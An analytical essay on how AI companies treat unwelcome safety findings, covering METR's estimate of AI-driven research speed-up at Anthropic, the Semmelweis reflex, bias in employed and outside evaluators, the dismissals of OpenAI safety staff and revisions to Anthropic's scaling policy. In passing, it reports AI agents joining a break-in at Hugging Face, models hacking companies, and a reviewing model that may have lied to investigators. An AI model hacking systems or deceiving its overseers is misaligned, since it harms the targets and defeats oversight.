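In its next public risk report, in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of that report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".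 Anthropic had some reason for its wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own figures implied.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with these findings on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.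 But METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

That same week, Anthropic had said in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

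Anthropic accepted the consequence of METR's finding, since the threshold counts as met whether the company observes a doubling or only expects one. It did not clearly accept that the doubling had already happened. The phrase "overall rate of progress" makes its position even less clear, because a rate of progress is something a company observes, and METR had measured it.

There were legitimate reasons to hold back. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7 times, which falls short if the policy requires AI by itself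 to double it. METR also compared recent progress with a later period than the policy does, one that ended in October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. Correcting for this could raise the figure, unless the fastest stretch of the policy's earlier period was quicker than METR's average.

But Anthropic's wording is also convenient. If the company had said it observed a doubling, people would have asked when it began, and METR's answer might have been July, before the August report said "not yet". Anthropic's declaration was about the future, so it left the August report uncorrected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter from the evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

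The Semmelweis reflex is a poor explanation for any of this, since Anthropic's leaders already believed that AI was speeding up their research. Dario Amodei had named it as his first concern in September. Most of the people surprised by the finding were outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either, he notes, but METR still reported the larger figure.

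If part of METR's finding has had no effect, the more likely reason is that other aims outweighed it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary written before the threshold announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the share documents to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. On that reading, Anthropic can believe everything METR found and still keep the same pace. The share sale may also have influenced the announcement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, and a company selling shares on that scale has legal reasons to disclose a risk early, whatever its scientists have concluded.

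### Cheap, or already public

A sceptic might say that companies act on warnings only when doing so requires little sacrifice or the harm is already public. For each response, the table shows whether outsiders knew about the problem when the company acted.

| Response | Before or after public exposure | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Before | Extra safeguards, but the launch went ahead |
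| Discarding part of Mythos Preview's training, February 2026 | Before | Three days of training |
| Freeze on training environments, April 2026 | Before | About a month without changes |
| Anthropic's move to security work, spring 2026 | Before | About 150 engineers reassigned and most new features paused |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | After | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
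| Anthropic's search for break-ins, July 2026 | Before for its own incidents, after for OpenAI's | Hacking tests stopped and some training paused for weeks |
| Restrictions on Astra, August 2026 | Before, though OpenAI was already under scrutiny | Delayed release and limited access |
| Anthropic's change of reading, September 2026 | After | A public correction |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold, November 2026 | After METR's report | Unclear |

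The sceptic's claim is wrong if taken literally, because moving 150 engineers and halting most new features is expensive, and nobody outside Anthropic was asking for it. But the only account comes from Anthropic, which published it a month after disclosing the break-ins, when it had good reason to want to look careful. The work also served the company's own interests, since better security protects its models from theft and models trained on broken tasks make worse products. A company that didn't care about safety might therefore have done some of the same things.

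The restrictions on Astra are a better test, because OpenAI alone knew the results and could have kept looking for a flaw in them. Still, OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face affair, and a leak would have been far more damaging than an announcement. A rating of Critical also advertises how capable a model is. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mocks Anthropic's July disclosure as a similar boast, that its models had broken into three companies. His criticism fits the July post better than the September one, in which Anthropic called its own models' behaviour misaligned and reckless.

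The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of the sceptic's claim. OpenAI's executives had put the schedule first when employees warned them about monitoring, and the company halted training only after the intrusion became public. But the intrusion also gave the executives much stronger evidence than the employees' emails had. The evidence and the publicity came within days of each other, so nobody can say which changed the executives' minds.

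### Why neither list gives a rate

We would learn very little from comparing the number of these cases with the number of warnings that companies discounted. The public mostly hears about failures that leaked or did visible damage, and about successes that a company chose to announce.

Two companies can have the same public record even if one is twice as likely to act on unwelcome safety findings. Suppose each receives 100 such findings, all of them sound. The first company acts on 90 and announces nine of those. It dismisses the other ten, and five of the dismissals leak. The second company acts on only 45 but also announces nine. It dismisses 55, and five of those dismissals leak.

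The real cases suggest that both filters are strong. Anthropic waited until the end of August to mention what it had done in February and April. The break-ins might never have come to light if Anthropic had not looked for them, and its first search missed one. Contracts can also filter the record. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but outsiders might never have heard of a review that it did veto. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, which at least lets readers know when something is missing.

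To calculate how often companies act on safety findings, researchers would need a count of all the findings, including those that companies didn't act on. A company could log each finding when a tester first reports it, before anyone knows how managers will respond, and later add the decision, the reason and the date. Outside reviewers could then draw a random sample and judge which findings were sound without being told what the company had decided. They would also need to sample reassuring results, or they would miss a company that examines only bad news closely.

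Anthropic's flags on training environments come closest to such a log. The company has said that reviewers wrongly dismissed some of them, but not how many. If outsiders rechecked 100 randomly chosen dismissals and found that eight of the flags had been right, the share of all dismissals that were wrong would probably be between 4% and 15%. This would be an actual rate, though for only one kind of finding at one company.

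A log of reported findings still omits problems that testers noticed but didn't report, and those they never noticed. To find these, reviewers would have to sample the raw test records. Anthropic's fourth break-in sat in such records from January to August and would not have appeared in a log of reported findings.

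## When the evaluator works for the company being evaluated

Any log of safety findings depends on the people who write it, and at an AI company most of them are employees. This may seem to undermine the comparison with Semmelweis, because a company that overrules its own testers is arguably just settling an internal disagreement. No one would call it a reflex if the company rejected an idea from its marketing department.

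### Does the reflex need an outsider?

Laid out in steps, the argument against the comparison is this:

Premise 1: The Semmelweis reflex occurs only when a group rejects a challenge from outside.

Premise 2: An AI company's testers belong to the group whose beliefs they challenge.

Conclusion: When an AI company dismisses its own testers' findings, the cause must be something other than the Semmelweis reflex.

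The conclusion follows from the premises, but Premise 1 is false. Semmelweis was a junior employee of the clinic he criticised, and his boss was Klein, whose teaching he blamed for the deaths. The definition of the reflex doesn't require an outsider either.

Someone defending the argument could reply that Semmelweis was only formally an insider. He was a Hungarian in an Austrian institution, his allies were Klein's rivals, and he had little power over how the hospital was run. But if the group includes only the people who make the decisions, most testers at AI companies are outside it too. At OpenAI, testers write a report, senior staff review it and the chief executive decides. A broader definition would include the testers, but it would also include Semmelweis, so neither definition makes both of the argument's premises true.

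The weaker claim that employment makes other explanations more likely still holds. A manager can move an employee to other work or decide who else reads her report, and the employee knows this before she starts the test. How much this matters depends on how a tester's position differs from that of a doctor in Vienna.

### How a tester's position differs from Semmelweis's

AI companies hire people to look for bad news, whereas nobody hired Semmelweis to find out whether doctors were killing their patients. The companies also decide in advance which results require which safeguards. This should make the reflex rarer, because a manager who has approved a test and a threshold has already accepted that a bad result is possible. Companies do sometimes act on bad results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of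 Astra around the start of October because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

Paying for tests can also make executives complacent. An executive with a large safety team may reason that if a model were dangerous, someone on the team would have said so. That reasoning repeats Westrum's fallacy of centrality unless the testers looked in the right places and felt free to report what they found.

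Vienna was also more open than an AI company. Wieger could watch the washings and publish the results, and other hospitals could correct Vienna's mistake by trying the washings themselves, as Michaelis could in Kiel. An outsider who doubts a company's test of an unreleased model can't repeat it, because the company holds the model and the records. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked OpenAI for the logs of its cybersecurity incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI did not release them and instead referred him to its own publications and to outside assessments. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since logs of a successful break-in could help other attackers. Even so, a mistake inside an AI company may last until the company releases the model or the model does some damage.

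Testers may also own part of the company, since many AI companies pay staff partly in equity. A tester can therefore lose money by finding a problem that delays a release. When David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026, some commenters online said that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they held and sold. They suspected that people start objecting on principle once they are rich. A kinder explanation is that people who are already rich can afford to lose money by speaking out, while colleagues still waiting for their shares can't. On either explanation, equity affects when people speak, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

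The beliefs an evaluator shares with the company are harder to see than any stock they own in it. People who think it is reckless to build advanced AI mostly don't apply for jobs building it, and those who do apply often believe that their employer is more careful than its rivals. A tester who believes this can scrutinize a reassuring result less than an alarming one, even without pressure from a manager.

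The settled belief at an AI company may also be that AI is dangerous. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and OpenAI's own founders had warned about uncontrolled AI. At such a company, a reassuring finding may be unwelcome. Suppose a careful trial shows that a model gives novices no useful help with making a pathogen. The sales team will be pleased, but the result is awkward for safety staff whose budget depends on the threat, and for executives who have told politicians that the threat is close. They may look harder for flaws in this trial than in an alarming one.

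If executives fear AI, their beliefs and commercial interests bias them in opposite directions, which helps in telling the two influences apart. If they play down an alarming result, their fear of AI can't be the reason, and money is a better guess. If they play down a reassuring result, the Semmelweis reflex is a better explanation than money.

People at an AI company can believe both that AI is dangerous and that their own company handles it responsibly. An alarming test result from the company's own model supports the first belief and contradicts the second. Vienna's doctors similarly knew that childbed fever was deadly, but many of them would not accept that they were spreading it.

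### Bias before there is a finding

Employment can also influence what testers examine, how hard they look and how they word the result, all before anyone has a finding to dismiss. Managers could then truthfully say that they had never overruled a tester, even if this influence had shaped the findings.

The choice of what to test matters most, because a company can't get bad results from a test it never runs. Before the GPT-4o update, no test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, so executives had no bad sycophancy score to reject. Testers can't measure everything, and omissions are often honest mistakes, but they look less honest if the omitted dangers are regularly the ones that would cost the company the most money if found.

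A company can also agree that a question is important and then give it too few resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. The team did research rather than testing products for release, so the shortage probably didn't hide any particular result. But it shows how a company can limit what its staff learn about a danger without disputing their findings.

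The result of a single test also depends on how much effort the tester makes. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task on 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and one who tries a hundred times has a 13% chance. A tester with a deadline may stop at ten and honestly report that the model never managed the task, even though a determined attacker could try thousands of times.

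If two of a hundred attempts succeed, whoever writes up the result can give that figure or write that the model "could not reliably complete the task". Both statements are true, but a board member who reads only the second has no reason to ask what happened in the two successful attempts.

To see how much an outsider should discount such reports, suppose testers run the earlier test on a model with a 5% prior probability of being dangerous. The test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that the testers, perhaps without noticing, write up one in three alarming results as reassuring.

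| Report | Probability of danger if the testers are unbiased | Probability of danger if they soften a third of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Alarming | 17% | 17% |

If testers who lean towards their company soften the same proportion of alarms about dangerous and safe models, their reassuring reports are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, but their alarming reports are still as strong evidence of danger as they would be without the bias. If they soften mainly the doubtful cases, the remaining alarms are even stronger evidence. A manager who suspects this bias should therefore discount his testers' reassurances, but has no reason to discount their warnings unless he thinks they also exaggerate danger, for example to protect their budget.

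### Auditors and the people who pay them

No experiment has measured which way AI companies' own evaluators are biased, but researchers have studied a similar conflict of interest among auditors. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, a 2010 paper by the psychologists Don Moore and Max Bazerman, with Lloyd Tanlu, reports experiments on it.

The participants read the same information about an invented company for sale and estimated its value. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors first gave a public valuation, then a private estimate that could earn them money if it came close to the judgement of impartial experts.

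The auditors' private estimates also favoured the client, even though at that point they were paid only for accuracy. If they had been knowingly adjusting their public figures to please the client, their private estimates should not have shown the same bias. In 2002, Bazerman, Moore and the economist George Loewenstein described an experiment of this kind in which the private estimates of the sellers' auditors averaged about 30% above those of the buyers' auditors. They concluded that the auditors believed their own biased figures.

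The same 2002 article also describes a test of professional auditors, who were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined working for the company than when they imagined working for an outside investor. The cases were invented, and the auditors had no real client to lose. Real jobs and equity might make the bias stronger, though concern for a professional reputation might restrain it.

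Unlike the Semmelweis reflex, which affects people who receive evidence, this bias affects the people who produce it. It is also hard to remove by hiring honest people, because a tester at an AI company could believe everything in her report and still have read every ambiguous result in her employer's favour.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a trial in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

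The economists worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. They randomly moved 233 factories to a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors. The economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

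Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

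The effect remained when the economists compared the same auditors under both systems, so the new rules apparently changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the repeat measurements or the pay. The comparison with AI has another weakness. An inspector can measure smoke again with a reliable instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but a second evaluation of an AI model may have the same flaws as the first.

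Even so, the two studies cover most of what might go wrong with an employed evaluator. People in the laboratory came to believe what suited their client, while many auditors in Gujarat probably knew their reports were false.

### The price of speaking

A tester who believes an alarming finding must still decide whether to report it, and whether to keep raising it after a manager disagrees. The most a tester could expect to lose by doing so has changed over time.

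Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed in May of that year that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

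Most people outside the company didn't know these terms existed, so they couldn't interpret what former employees did or didn't say. *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post from May 2024, mentions that William Saunders, a member of the superalignment team, had resigned that February without explanation. When someone asked why, he answered "no comment". An outsider couldn't tell whether he had nothing to add or didn't feel free to speak.

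Sam Altman replied to the Vox story that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have existed and he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Altman may have signed papers he hadn't read closely, and nobody has shown that OpenAI ever used the power. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, as long as they believe it might.

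In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* prints in full. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and stop punishing staff who raise concerns about risk. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

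Two years later, speaking out looked much safer. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 about being able to control the pace of development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. This is good evidence that staff can express a general worry in public, but weaker evidence that a tester can do the same with a specific finding. She can't share the risk with a thousand colleagues, her employer is unlikely to endorse her complaint, and she may have to disclose confidential information to prove her point.

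### Three dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with the company centred on confidential information. When The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and had broken the trust its work depended on.

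The three replied a week later with a four-page letter, and each also gave a personal account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out their versions. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. He said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

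Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company.

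In the letter, the researchers also deny leaking the concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra that had appeared in the press on 1 September. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). These bodies are supposed to receive safety findings at OpenAI.

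OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, involving a number of violations, but did not say what they were.

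Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule that the company usually doesn't enforce, and the company can decide to enforce it because she has become inconvenient. To tell whether that happened here, an investigator would need to know what information the three shared, whether METR already had a right to see it, and how OpenAI treated other employees who handled information the same way. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July after serving as its chief futurist, also thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such drastic action was justified, though he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss the details of a dismissal, but until somebody does, outsiders have no good basis for choosing between the accounts.

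OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later gave his account in a long interview. Mowshowitz summarises the interview in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a letter calling for the board to resign, and had written a memo criticising the company's security. He said he was officially fired for sharing a document with outside researchers for comment, which he had done after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI later said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Both cases involved people worried about safety who had contact with outsiders, and a disagreement over whether the shared material was sensitive. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and safety researchers have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, so they have more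 chances to innocently break a rule against sharing sensitive material.

The effect on colleagues is the same whoever is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the simplest precaution is to talk to outside evaluators as little as possible. The letter says that former colleagues had already become "afraid to speak". That claim comes from people with a grievance, but it fits what employees told Milliken and her colleagues about why they kept quiet. OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing any secrets by stating exactly what staff may tell METR.

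### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI voluntarily and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the drafting of the current version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so few people were better placed to see how OpenAI turned findings into published reports. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough".

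Constantin quotes Robinson as saying that his former colleagues are smart and "try to make good choices", but that the company isn't taking the necessary care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

He mainly criticized trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

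If he is right, employed evaluators have a problem that has little to do with anyone's beliefs. A company that learns from its failures will respond well to an incident, because it is used to that kind of evidence, but a tester's finding is usually a prediction of something that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 fits this description fairly well, since the company did far more after the intrusion than after the warnings.

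A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this describes better safeguards, but Robinson was complaining about the pace, so he could accept it without changing his mind. The shelved Astra launch is a better answer, since a company that always put its launches first would have gone ahead. But one shelved launch can't show whether the testers had enough time before the other twelve.

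### Whether outside evaluators escape

Bringing in outside evaluators may not solve this problem, because they can also depend on the company. Under the old system in Gujarat, the auditors worked for other organisations but depended on the factories for their next contract, and their reports were badly wrong. Outside evaluators of AI models may refuse payment, as METR did for its Hugging Face inquiry, and still depend on the company for access.

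The report by Wijk and colleagues is unusually open about the terms of that inquiry.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance, including one that OpenAI requested on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI over three visits, up from a planned two days |
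| Payment | None, except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' runs and a copy of the message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms |
| Protection for the investigators | They could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing on how to describe the gap |

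The scope left out three questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The answers might have embarrassed OpenAI more than anything in the report. The same sort of choice, made before testing begins, can affect employed testers, since nobody has to dismiss the answer to a question outside the scope. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that three people could hardly have answered these questions properly in six days.

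Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

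In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to OpenAI suggested that the company might have limited the audit. The published terms show that it did, but whether it did so to protect itself is much less clear. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records, some of which they already had. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" during that last visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if it hadn't, the report would have been wrong in important ways.

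METR also admitted that it was under pressure. The investigators changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

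Moore and his colleagues' experiments are a reason not to treat that last assurance as conclusive, because the auditors in them would presumably have stood by their conclusions too. But METR disclosed the conflict, which the auditors in Gujarat did not, and it reported unfavorable findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In November it also published an estimate of Anthropic's research speed that fit poorly with the company's August risk report. If concern about access distorted the Hugging Face report, it probably affected the wording, or what METR agreed not to investigate, more than the answers METR gave.

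Outside evaluators also need help from insiders. METR's investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and Korbak handled their technical questions. In their letter, the fired researchers worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did start its pilot with four embedded outside organisations the following month, but how much outsiders learn will still depend on whether staff feel safe answering their questions.

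An outside evaluator is freer to report a problem than an employed one but less likely to find it. Suppose employed testers find 80% of a model's serious problems and plainly report 60% of those, while outside evaluators find 40% and plainly report 95% of those. The employed testers reveal 48% of the problems and the outsiders 38%. If the two groups' results are independent, together they reveal 68%.

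Now suppose staff become afraid to talk. The outsiders find only 20% of the problems, because nobody tells them where to look, and the employed testers report only 40% of what they find. The combined figure drops to 45%, which is less than the employed testers managed alone before.

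## Rules that make wrongful dismissal less likely

A tester who is afraid to report a finding needs to know that the company can't fire her for it, but that assurance doesn't help a tester whose manager has heard her finding and doesn't believe it. Each rule that companies and governments have tried addresses a particular failure and has a drawback.

| What goes wrong | Rule that might prevent it | Main cost |
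|---|---|---|
| A manager finds reasons to doubt an unwelcome result | Decide on the response before anyone sees the result | The response may no longer make sense when the time comes |
| Work continues because nobody can prove the danger | Pause unless someone can show that the alarm is false | Pauses for false alarms |
| The finding never reaches anyone who can act | Give testers a second route to the top, outside the project | More staff and slower decisions |
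| A tester keeps quiet for fear of losing her job | Protect her by law | Companies lose some control over confidential information |
| The company believes the finding but hides or outweighs it | Require disclosure and outside audits | Fees, delays and a risk to trade secrets |

A good rule should work even when a manager is sure the warning is wrong, so none of these rules requires managers to become more open-minded.

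### Deciding before the result is known

The best evidence that committing in advance helps comes from psychology journals. A journal normally decides whether to publish a study after editors and reviewers have seen the results. With a registered report, they judge the question and method first, and agree to publish whatever the researchers find.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared how often results supported the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. They did so in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Psychologists probably don't predict correctly 96% of the time. More likely, many results that don't support the hypothesis go unpublished, or come to support it through choices researchers make while analysing the data.

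Researchers chose the format themselves, so this was not an experiment. They may prefer registered reports for risky ideas, or for repeating studies they already doubt, and either preference would lower the share of positive results. Scheel and colleagues say only that less biased publication and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation. But the gap is so wide that prior commitment would have a strong effect even if it explained only half of it.

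A threshold in a safety framework applies the same idea to AI. If a company has said that an ability requires certain safeguards, a manager can't decide after seeing the score that the ability was never important. But a registered report is an agreement between a journal, which can't back out because it dislikes the result, and researchers, who can't quietly change the hypothesis. An AI company that writes its own framework has no second party to hold it to the agreement.

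### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model reached a new level of capability before the company had adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without this promise.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. For example, a report from the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". Another was that governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set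 the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments were futile "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The thresholds had also turned out to be vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

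*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports another reason, the one that matters most for handling unwelcome findings. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A severe response fixed in advance is supposed to stop people from explaining a result away, but it also gives them a stronger motive to do so while the result is still ambiguous. Mild responses create less of this pressure. Anthropic could apply the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure they were necessary, partly because the safeguards did not stop the launch.

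Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had basically abandoned hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He meant that without a fixed limit, a company can accept a little more risk each time without any single step causing alarm. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

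Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They pointed out that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while a report that admits a risk is too high and then justifies the release will attract less attention. On balance, though, they accepted the change because they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had never thought the company likely to pause, and a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause for cases where a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

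That is a fair defence of the revision, but accepting it means accepting the critics' main point about such promises. If nobody expected Anthropic to keep the promise when it became hard to keep, it was a weak protection against dismissal from the start. It did have some effect. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

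The revision log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how easily a company can change its rules. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring its stricter security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by employees. That may be correct, but a company that changes a requirement days before it applies can't expect outsiders to simply trust its explanation.

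In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, however much AI was contributing. This made the threshold harder to reach, but METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later already met it, and in November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The declaration did not cover its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the model's safety document, dated the day before the declaration, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

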